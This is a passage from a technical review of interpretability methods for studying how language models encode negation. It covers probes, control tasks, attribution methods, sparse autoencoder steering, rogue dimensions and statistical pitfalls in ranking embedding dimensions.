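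| 6 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| 12 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.89 |

Chance accuracy is 0.5, so a linear probe can detect negation from any of the three words, and it does so best from the verb. Probes on the subject were much less accurate in the encoders of two translation models. In their last layers, accuracy was 0.77 and 0.78 on the templates, and only 0.64 and 0.53 on SICK.

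Celikkanat and colleagues then removed the probe's direction from every vector, trained a new probe on what was left, and removed its direction too. After two rounds, accuracy was about 0.5. But when they applied the removal learned on the templates to SICK, new probes still detected negation fairly well in most of BERT's vectors. The removal transferred much better in the translation models. They conclude that BERT's vectors contain more surface-level information specific to each data set.

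The difference between weights and mean shifts may also explain why a removal fails to transfer to another data set, even if the model represents negation identically in both. In the formality example, removing the direction (1, −1) leaves only the sum of the two dimensions, from which a probe can reach about 60% accuracy. If a second data set had the same negation signal but little variation in formality, say a variance of 0.04, a probe would still reach about 94% accuracy after the same removal.

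Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2023), in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, extended the experiment to ordinary text and to any word in the sentence. They took 40,000 sentences with one "not" and 40,000 without, and picked a random word from each, excluding "not" itself and auxiliaries such as "did". A small non-linear probe then predicted from that word's vector whether the sentence contained "not". Accuracy was between 72% and 77% in four versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

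They also tried the same task with words that have nothing to do with negation. Using the larger RoBERTa, they got these accuracies:

| Word to detect | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| not | 76.6 |
| often | 77.1 |
| big | 75.2 |
| house | 79.1 |
| wrote | 81.2 |

The probes for the other four words had less than half as much training data, yet three of them did better than the probe for "not". The traces of "not" may therefore arise simply because a word's vector generally carries information about its neighbours. If so, they are evidence of a cue detector, but not necessarily of a representation of negated meaning.

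Scope gave a similar result. At equal distances from "not", accuracy was 2.6 to 3.5 points higher for words inside its scope than for words outside it. But the other four words were also detected more accurately from within their own clause, by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Kletz and colleagues suggest that the models may simply encode clause boundaries, which often coincide with negation scope.

One of their tests does go beyond detecting the presence of "not". They hid a word from the "any" or "some" family ("anyone", "something" and so on) and trained probes to predict which family it belonged to. English allows "Sam didn't find any books" but not "Sam found any books", so the probes should do better if the model tracks the effects of negation. Overall accuracy was 57% to 69%. In negated sentences with "any", accuracy was 1.4 to 8.7 points higher when the probes used words inside the scope of the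 negation than when they used words outside it. Kletz and colleagues caution that the probes may have picked up other regularities in sentences with "any".

Zhou and colleagues reduced activations from Llama-3.1-8B to two dimensions, applied LDA, and found one direction that approximately separates negated phrases from affirmed ones.

Tan and Blanco used a probe to predict whether the next sentence would contain negation, given only a 384-dimensional embedding of the current one. Accuracy was nearly 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's input did not include the next sentence, so it could not have been detecting a negation cue there. In natural text, some of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from content that tends to accompany negation, and 50% may be too low a baseline.

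### Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A probe is itself a trained model, so high accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned and not how the network represents negation. The problem is easiest to see with random labels. By a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965, the probability that a linear probe can perfectly separate N randomly labelled points in d dimensions is the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses. (The points must not line up in special ways.)

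A linear probe can almost certainly fit random labels on 1,000 points in general position in BERT's 768 dimensions, since the probability equals that of getting at most 768 heads in 999 fair coin tosses. The probability falls to one half at 1,538 points. Perfect accuracy on 1,000 training examples is therefore no evidence of a negation signal.

Testing on held-out data reveals this kind of memorisation, because learning random labels for the training points does not help a probe predict random labels for new ones. But it does not reveal whether a probe has memorised word types (distinct words, however many times each occurs). For example, "anymore" appears mostly in negated sentences. A probe that learned to recognise "anymore" would do well on new sentences that contain it, even if the model represented nothing about negation beyond the identity of the words.

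Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their main task was to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word type a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

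| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large non-linear probe is far better at memorising. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

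Celikkanat and colleagues' design already prevents this kind of memorisation. None of their test words appear in the training data, so a probe could do no better than chance on random word labels. Minimal pairs also help, because the words shared by the two sentences appear equally often with each label. Neither precaution rules out a probe that detects only the word "not". Kletz and colleagues' comparison with "often" and "house" is a more useful control for that.

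*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags in control tasks do not resemble natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe. If the vectors make it easy to tell words apart, the representation also contributes to that success. Low selectivity therefore does not prove that a probe has learned the real task by itself.

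*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to accuracy: how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. One version of the method sends the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each block. With two possible labels, the total is:

description length = t − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Each of the first t labels takes one bit to encode, because no probe has been trained yet. For each later label, pᵢ is the probability that the current probe assigns to the correct answer, so a confident correct prediction adds almost no bits.

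Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and a probe guesses until it has seen 50 of them, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.98. The description length is 50 + 950 × 0.029, or about 78 bits. For a second probe that needs 800 labels to reach the same level, the length is about 806 bits. The two probes become equally accurate, but the first needs much less data, which suggests that the vectors make the concept easy to extract. Random tags for word types take longer to learn because the probe has to see each word first.

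### Control tasks in "Concept Energy"

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used control tasks to study when language models learn concepts. They trained probes for 12 linguistic properties, none of them negation, on 19 snapshots of two Pythia models taken during training. They used selectivity, not raw accuracy, to measure how decodable each property was.

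They also asked whether training was putting pressure on the directions that the probe uses. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and the loss gradient shows which small changes to an activation would alter the loss most. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of the squared gradient that lies in the probe's directions and divided it by the share expected for the same number of random directions. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the optimization engagement (OE). They then subtracted the OE of a probe trained on random word labels:

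Concept Energy = OE(real task) − OE(control task)

If the real probe has an OE of 3 and the control probe has an OE of 1, the Concept Energy is 2, which means the real probe's directions capture four times as much of the gradient as the control probe's, each measured relative to random directions. From training step 64 on, Concept Energy was positive in 90% of measurements in the larger model and 87% in the smaller one.

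Subtracting the control made the measure less sensitive to the amount of training data. When Wang and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on as little as 1/64 of the data, peak OE rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value, while peak Concept Energy stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its own.

Selectivity was negative at every snapshot for two properties, the distance between grammatically linked words and a word's depth in the sentence structure. Random word labels were easier to predict than the real ones because word identity was so easy to read from the activations. But selectivity for both still rose during training, so the models were apparently learning something about these properties.

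Wang and colleagues note that Concept Energy does not show whether the model relies on a concept, and that the probe's directions can include correlates of the concept. Because those directions come from probe weights, they may also include dimensions that only cancel noise, like the formality dimension above.

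## What do attribution scores add?

Contrast scores and probes use only a model's activations. They can show that a dimension differs between negated and affirmative sentences, but not whether changing that dimension would change the output. Attribution also uses how the network's output responds to its activations. The researcher picks one number to explain, F, such as the log-probability of "bad" as the next word minus that of "good". An attribution method then divides F, or a change in F, among dimensions, tokens or components.

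### Gradients and saturation

The simplest score is gradient times activation change. If the activation is h⁰ for the affirmative sentence and h¹ for the negated one, the score of dimension k is:

(h¹ₖ − h⁰ₖ) × ∂F/∂hₖ

The gradient of F is made up of the derivatives ∂F/∂hₖ, each of which is the rate at which F changes when dimension k alone changes slightly. A dimension gets a large score only if negation changes it and the output is sensitive to it, so a negation signal that the model doesn't use gets a score of zero.

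A gradient describes F only near one point, which can mislead. Suppose that two dimensions each signal negation, and that:

F = min(h₁ + h₂, 1)

Negation moves the activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so F rises from 0 to 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either dimension has no effect on F. Because of this saturation, the gradient there is zero and both dimensions score zero, even though they caused the whole change. The gradient at the starting point gives each dimension a score of 1, for a total of 2, which is twice the actual change.

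Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network with the same behaviour to show that removing inputs one at a time can fail too. If either h₁ or h₂ goes back to 0 while the other stays at 1, F is still 1, because the two dimensions are redundant. F drops to 0 only when both are removed.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along the straight line from h⁰ to h¹:

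IGₖ = (h¹ₖ − h⁰ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hₖ dt, with the derivative taken at h⁰ + t(h¹ − h⁰)

In the example, both dimensions equal t along the line. The derivative of F with respect to each dimension is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5 and each dimension scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the actual change in F. Integrated gradients scores always add up to the actual change in the function.

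*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients and a requirement called sensitivity. If two inputs differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients violate this requirement wherever the output has flattened. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove that, for each of several sets of requirements, integrated gradients is the only method within a certain class that satisfies the whole set.

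These requirements concern how to divide up a change, and a reasonable division does not necessarily predict what happens when a researcher removes something. Compare the capped sum with a product, for the same move from (0, 0) to (1, 1):

| F | Gradient × change at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients | Drop in F from removing one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(h₁ + h₂, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
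| h₁ × h₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients can give the same scores whether removing one dimension has no effect or eliminates the whole output, as it does when the output is a product of the dimensions. Negation may often be closer to the product. In Zhou and colleagues' example, neither "not" nor "amphibian" favours the right answer by itself, so much of the effect must come from the combination.

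The scores also depend on the starting point. In the capped sum, moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) gives both dimensions a score of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a starting point by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For negation, the affirmative half of a minimal pair is a natural choice. If the starting point were a vector of zeros, the scores would also include the effects of the topic and everything else in the sentence.

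### Estimating the effect of a swap

Activation patching measures a component's effect more directly. The researcher runs the model on one sentence, replaces one component's activation with its value from another sentence, and measures the change in F. For instance, the researcher could insert an activation from "The project is not successful" into the run on "The project is successful". This takes a separate run for every component.

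Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients. If the swap changes an activation from h to h + Δh, the estimate is:

F(h + Δh) − F(h) ≈ Δh · ∇F(h)

Here ∇F(h) is the gradient before the swap, so this is gradient times activation change again. It is a first-order estimate, so it treats F as linear. In the capped sum, starting from (0, 0), it correctly predicts that raising h₁ to 1 raises F by 1. But it predicts that raising both dimensions to 1 raises F by 2, when F actually rises by 1.

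Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study how large such errors are in language models. The leading part of the error is:

½ Δhᵀ H Δh

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. If F = h² and h goes from 1 to 2, the first-order estimate is 2 and the Hessian term is 1, which add up to the correct change in F of 3. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the Hessian term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score, which is 0.5 here. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

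They find that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from the component itself. In three model families, the output's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). A correction based on the component's curvature produced errors above 750%. Using the full Hessian term and splitting the swap into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

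The reliability score can miss an error that arises further along the path. The capped sum has no curvature at (0, 0), so the score for raising both dimensions is a perfect 0, even though the estimate is 2 and the true value is 1. Zhang and Wang's error bound assumes a smooth function, which rules out the sharp corner at the cap, but rounding the corner slightly would leave much the same problem. In this example, splitting the swap into five steps reduces the estimate to 1.2.

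### Which token pairs make two texts similar?

For a text encoder, the number to explain is usually the similarity of two embeddings. Integrated gradients doesn't apply directly, because similarity comes from interactions between the features of two inputs, as *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) explains. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended it to encoders that embed two texts separately and compare them. If e(a) and e(b) are the embeddings, the similarity score is e(a)·e(b), and the method divides it into:

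Aᵢⱼ = (a − r)ᵢ × [J(a)ᵀJ(b)]ᵢⱼ × (b − r)ⱼ

The indices i and j run over the numbers that represent each text at some layer of the encoder, and r is a reference made of padding tokens. J, the integrated Jacobian, holds the derivative of every embedding dimension with respect to every input number, averaged along the line from the reference to the text. Adding up the entries for each pair of tokens gives a table with one row per token of the first text and one column per token of the second, and the whole table sums to the similarity score.

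Suppose an encoder added up one number per token: −2 for "not", 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Both "not good" and "bad" would have the embedding −1, so their similarity would be 1. The pair "not" and "bad" would contribute 2 to that similarity, and "good" and "bad" would contribute −1.

Summing instead over all the tokens, while keeping the embedding dimensions separate, gives eₖ(a)eₖ(b) for dimension k. Cao used the same term, divided by the vectors' lengths, to split the cosine by dimension. Integrated Jacobians add the connection to particular tokens.

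To make the table add up exactly, Möller and colleagues had to shift the embeddings so that the reference became zero, replace the cosine with an unscaled product, and fine-tune the encoder. The best modified encoder's correlation with human similarity ratings (×100) was 85.9, compared with 87.6 for the standard version. According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a 2024 follow-up by Möller's group approximates the scores for unmodified encoders, and these correlate well enough with the exact scores. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) applies the method to pairs of image regions and caption words.

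In Möller and colleagues' best encoder, the largest 5% of the token-pair scores added up to 77% of the similarity on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Positive and negative scores cancel, so a partial sum can be far above 100% of the total or below zero. In the example above, the largest score alone is 200% of the total. The standard deviation fell below 5% only when the sum included at least 78% of the pairs. A few pairs can therefore dominate a similarity score, but a list of the top pairs is not a reliable explanation of it.

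The largest scores mostly went to nouns and verbs, but the analysis was a pilot study of parts of speech and did not measure negation cues separately, so it cannot show that "not" has little weight. It gives only two examples of negation. In the first, the encoder matched "not … good" in one text to "bad" in the other. In the second, "poorly" reduced the similarity when Möller and colleagues attributed the similarity to layers 7 and 11, but this effect disappeared at the output layer, where 95% of all scores were positive.

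*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) scores token pairs with a different method. In models not fine-tuned for similarity, the method often gave high scores to pairs of identical tokens. Such matching may explain the word-overlap effect that Frias found.

### Why activations alone do not determine the effect of an edit

Researchers often choose sparse autoencoder latents by how well their activity correlates with a concept, then use those latents to steer the model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this kind of evidence does not in general determine what an intervention will do.

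Two prompts are enough to show why. Suppose that their activations are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and that the outputs are 0 and 1. Each of these functions fits the observations perfectly:

- F = h₁
- F = h₁ + 10h₂
- F = h₁ − 10h₂

Raising h₂ by 0.1 changes the output by 0, 1 or −1, depending on the true function. Every correlation, difference of means or probe weight calculated from the two prompts is the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to identify the true function.

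The same problem arises whenever the average edit lies partly outside the span of the observed differences (the set of all weighted sums of the differences between observed activations). Researchers then can't determine the size or the sign of the effect from observations unless they have other grounds for ruling out the alternative functions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most 11, so each span had at most ten dimensions. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the span.

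That figure partly reflects the small groups, and more prompts would cover more of the space. The mean paired difference δ is a weighted sum of observed differences, so this proof does not cover adding δ to the activations it came from. But the outputs at a few points don't determine the function's slope. For example, h and h³ are equal at −1, 0 and 1, but their slopes at 1 are 1 and 3. A researcher who has the model can avoid the problem by calculating the gradient.

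### Three reasons a probe mispredicts an edit

Guo and colleagues also explain how far a probe's prediction can be from the first-order effect of an edit. Their probe is a regression that predicts the output, here the log-probability of the correct answer, from the strength of one latent's direction at the final token. The probe-implied change is the regression's slope times the edit's average change to that strength.

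Let u be the edit on a given prompt and g the gradient of the output there. The attribution of the edit is the mean of u·g over prompts, and the gap is:

probe-implied change − attribution = v·(b − ḡ) + (v − ū)·ḡ − mean[(u − ū)·(g − ḡ)]

The bars mark averages over prompts. The vector b is the slope of the best linear fit that predicts the output from the whole activation. The edit changes the probe's reading, and the vector v is the shift in the whole activation that typically accompanies the same change across prompts.

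The first term, the Stein residual, arises because the probe's slope compares different prompts, while the gradient measures how the output changes near each prompt's activation. The two can differ when the output is a curved function of the activation. The second, the omitted-variable term, arises because other dimensions usually vary along with the one the probe reads, but the edit leaves them unchanged. For example, if negated sentences are also longer, the slope of a probe on a negation latent includes the effects of length, but steering with that latent doesn't make the sentence longer.

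The third term is the edit-gradient covariance. It is zero when the edit is the same on every prompt, as in ordinary steering. An ablation removes all of a latent's activity, so the edit is larger on prompts where the latent is more active, and the output may also be more sensitive there.

Guo and colleagues give an example of each term by itself. The last column below is the average change in F when the edit is carried out in full:

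| Source of the gap | Activations | F | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Full change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | h³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | h₁ = h₂ | h₂ | add 1 to h₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | h²/4 | set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the third row, the probe is exactly right about the full change and the attribution is wrong. The formula measures the distance between the probe and a first-order estimate, so a large gap alone does not show that the probe is wrong. Establishing that requires a comparison with real interventions.

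### Predictions compared with measured effects

Guo and colleagues made this comparison on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one sparse autoencoder per model. The eleven tasks included country capitals, antonyms and simple addition, but not negation.

They first steered with the latents that had the largest probe slopes. These slopes were typically about 130 to 400 times the measured effect, and the attribution was closer to the measured effect for all 380 combinations of latent and task. The size of the probe's error is more informative than the attribution's success. The attribution should do well here, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

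Ablating single latents is a harder test. Guo and colleagues set each latent to zero at every token except the first, and checked whether each method predicted the direction of the change. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient (%) | Correct sign, probe (%) | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 | 0.026 | 0.329 |
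| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's 17–35% is worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the final token, so it predicts no change when a latent is active only earlier in the prompt. Probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens mostly avoided this problem, but they still overstated the attribution several times over and disagreed with its sign in 16–54% of cases. The probe's disadvantage is therefore real, though the sign percentages exaggerate it.

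A feature-importance method based on observed activations can rank a latent first even when ablating a lower-ranked one has a larger effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the method ranked first out of 39 raised the probability to only 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results.

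More systematically, they used each method to choose sets of up to ten latents and ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. Their advantage over the feature-importance method was less certain. A large effect alone is not enough to identify a negation feature. If F is the preference for "bad" over "good", a latent for unpleasant topics could have a high attribution even if it is unrelated to negation.

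First-order estimates also become less accurate as interventions get larger. Guo and colleagues tested this on latents chosen by the feature-importance method. With steering steps equal to each latent's maximum observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the latents, depending on the model. With steps five times as large, this rose to 65–74%. Attribution also became less reliable for identifying the latent with the largest effect per unit of steering. It was correct in all 28 combinations of model and task with steps of one standard deviation, but in only 5 with the largest steps, where guessing would get about 3.

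As with the capped sum, the estimates for several latents can each be right by themselves and still add up to a wrong total. When Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents on a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the log-probability of "Italian" fell by 0.142 and 0.066 standard deviations, although the summed estimates had predicted rises of 0.176 and 0.316.

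## When is a signal concentrated in a few dimensions an artefact?

Contrast scores, probe weights and attribution can all be used to rank dimensions. The top few can hold most of the total score even when the model does not store negation there. This can result from the choice of coordinates, from one dimension with unusually large values, or from searching hundreds of dimensions for the best ones. Even if a few dimensions are enough to detect negation, many other small sets may do equally well.

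There are two common measures of concentration. If sⱼ is the score of dimension j, such as its mean shift, the top-k share is the sum of the k largest squared scores divided by the sum of all the squared scores. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions share the total:

PR = (Σⱼ sⱼ²)² / Σⱼ sⱼ⁴

The participation ratio is 1 when only one dimension has a non-zero score, and it equals the number of dimensions when all the scores are the same size. For the toy direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), the top dimension's share is 64% and the participation ratio is about 1.9.

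These numbers need to be compared with those for a random direction, which is also somewhat concentrated. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a participation ratio of about 256, and its 11 largest coordinates hold about 11% of its squared length. If the squared length were spread evenly, these figures would be 768 and 1.4%.

### Rotating the coordinates

Suppose that negation shifts a four-dimensional vector by (1, 0, 0, 0). After a suitable rotation of the space, the same shift is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The top dimension's share falls from 100% to 25%, and the participation ratio rises from 1 to 4. But every length and angle stays the same, and so does the output of every linear probe, provided that its weights rotate too:

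(Rw)·(Rx) = w·x

A rotation can also concentrate a signal that was spread over many dimensions. For any linear probe, a researcher can rotate the space so that the probe's direction becomes the first axis, and that one coordinate then contains all the information the probe used. A claim that negation is concentrated in a few dimensions therefore means little unless the model's original coordinates are special in some way.

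Individual coordinates are special after an elementwise nonlinearity, a function that the network applies to each coordinate separately. For example, a common one replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The rotation changed the result, so the network's computation depends on the choice of coordinates. The hidden units in a transformer's MLPs are coordinates that come out of such a function.

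The residual stream has no such function. Each layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices, and adjusting these matrices could cancel any rotation of the stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, confirmed this on a model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced its normalisation step with one that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Rotating the stream at random and adjusting the matrices to match then changed the model's loss by much less than a different random seed would.

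If the coordinates were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread over all of them. Its typical share in each would be 1/√d of its length, or about 0.036 in 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found something quite different. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took values beyond ±6, far out in the tails. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3. (When the coordinates average zero, the participation ratio of an activation is simply the number of dimensions divided by the kurtosis, so this is the same comparison with a random direction as before.)

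### Why training favours some coordinates

Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors as causes, and suspected Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models. Adam divides the step in each coordinate by a running estimate of the gradient's size in that coordinate. On the first step, a gradient of (3, 4) therefore produces a move along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), the direction of the gradient. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases.

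Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum, though the latter took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam's adaptive steps but calculated them in a rotated coordinate system, which almost eliminated the extreme values. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) predicts that other optimisers that scale each coordinate separately, such as RMSProp and Adafactor, will depend similarly on the coordinates, but that Muon and Shampoo will not.

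So the coordinates of a trained model are not arbitrary, but that doesn't mean they line up with concepts. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined whether they do in 12 language models, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each linguistic feature, they found the coordinate that correlated best with it on one part of the data, then measured the correlation on another part. The features included correct word endings, grammaticality and emotional ratings of words, but not negation.

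Random rotations lowered the correlation by 0.018 to 0.054 on average, depending on the set of features. The best rotation found beat the original coordinates in all 12 models, usually by a wide margin. Single coordinates are therefore slightly better than random directions for locating a feature, but much worse than well-chosen directions.

To check this for negation, a researcher can apply the same random rotation to all the embeddings, repeat the whole ranking, and count how many dimensions a classifier now needs. If the number is about the same as before, the short list is not evidence of anything special about the model's own coordinates.

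### One oversized dimension

De Varda and colleagues had to leave out the first token of each sentence because, in most of their models, its activations were so large that they inflated the results. Single dimensions can cause a similar problem. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that one dimension in the final layer of the language model XLNet had an average value of 180, while the other 767 averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

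If that dimension were exactly 180 for every token, it would add 32,400 to the squared length of each vector, and the other 767 together would add about 460. The vectors of two unrelated tokens would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Reversing the sign of the other 767 values in a vector would still leave it with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original.

A constant like this would bring all the cosines closer together without changing which pairs are most similar. In practice the large dimensions vary, so they also affect the similarity ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed a single dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. They found that one to five such "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine in the later layers of all four transformers they tested.

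Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the problem in nineteen encoders. The three below are close relatives of those in Karwa and Singh's study. The third column is the participation ratio, with variances in place of squared scores:

| Encoder | Share of variance in the largest coordinate | Effective number of dimensions | Mean cosine of random pairs |
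|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | 2 of 768 | 0.996 |
| BERT | 1.5% | 50 of 768 | 0.549 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.3% | 170 of 768 | 0.016 |

Most encoders trained for similarity were like the last one. Nine of the nineteen encoders had more than 1% of their variance in one coordinate, and most of those nine were plain language models. When Parupudi removed the ten directions of greatest variance from these nine, the correlation between cosine similarity and the correct labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten encoders, removing the top directions slightly lowered the correlation, so a direction with high variance is not necessarily noise.

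Any score that multiplies coordinates has the same weakness as the cosine. Cao's triplet score multiplies a sentence's value in a dimension by the difference between its paraphrase and its negation there. If the sentence's value is 180 and the other two differ by 0.5 for some unrelated reason, the product is 90. An ordinary dimension with a value of 1, which negation really does change by 1, gets a score of 1. (Dividing by the lengths of the vectors shrinks both scores about equally.)

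The mean paired difference is safer because subtraction removes a large constant, but a large variance can still distort it. Suppose negation shifts an ordinary dimension by 1 and has no effect on a large dimension whose paired differences have a standard deviation of 50. With 1,000 pairs, the large dimension's average difference will typically differ from zero by about 50/√1,000, or 1.6, so it will outrank the ordinary dimension slightly more than half the time.

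The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean μⱼ and dividing by its standard deviation σⱼ:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

In the example, dividing each shift by the standard deviation of the differences gives the large dimension a score of about 0.03. If the ordinary dimension has a standard deviation of 1, it keeps its score of 1. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer of every model. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance.

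Standardising rescales each original dimension separately, so the result still depends on the choice of coordinates. It also makes a nearly constant dimension count as much as any other. Karwa and Singh's Wilcoxon test and mutual information don't require standardising, because multiplying a dimension by 100 changes neither. Recursive feature elimination does require it, because a dimension with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect.

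Large values also don't show how much the model uses a dimension. Setting XLNet's or GPT-2's dominant dimensions to zero in the final layer barely changed the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions often respond to full stops and to the first position in the text. But in *BERT Busters* (2021), disabling a few outlier dimensions throughout BERT-family models sharply reduced performance, even though it changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters. An outlier dimension can therefore be essential to a model without being a negation feature.

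### Picking the best of 768

Suppose that none of an embedding's 768 dimensions has anything to do with negation. Testing each dimension at p < 0.01 will still flag about 8 of them on average, since 768 × 0.01 = 7.68. A researcher who reports only those 8 will appear to have found a compact negation signal. Dividing the threshold by 768, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false discovery below 1%.

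A dimension that passes the stricter threshold may still carry very little information. If negation shifts a dimension by 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences, then with 1,000 pairs:

z = 0.2 × √1,000 ≈ 6.3

A dimension can have a p-value below one in a billion and, if the differences are Gaussian, still move in the expected direction in only 58% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A hundred such dimensions with independent noise would together give the right sign in 98% of pairs, although no small group of them would predict it well.

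Testing dimensions on the same pairs used to choose them also inflates accuracy. If you chose the 20 dimensions with the largest shifts out of 768 dimensions of pure noise, using 100 pairs, and added them up with matching signs, the total would have the right sign on about 88% of those pairs but only half of new ones. With 1,000 pairs, accuracy on the pairs used for selection would be about 64%. This kind of selection is therefore very unlikely to explain the accuracy of about 93% that Karwa and Singh got from BERT's top dimensions, even if they ranked the dimensions on all their sentences.

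Permuting the labels accounts for the whole search at once. For minimal pairs, the researcher tosses a coin for each pair to decide which sentence to call "negated", then repeats everything: ranking the dimensions, choosing the best, training the classifier and testing it. After many repetitions:

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

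A fair comparison sets the score of the best dimension in the real data against the score of the best dimension in each shuffled run, even if that is a different dimension each time, because the researcher also chose the real dimension by searching for the best one. This would be a useful test of the near-perfect score of BERT's dimension 544.

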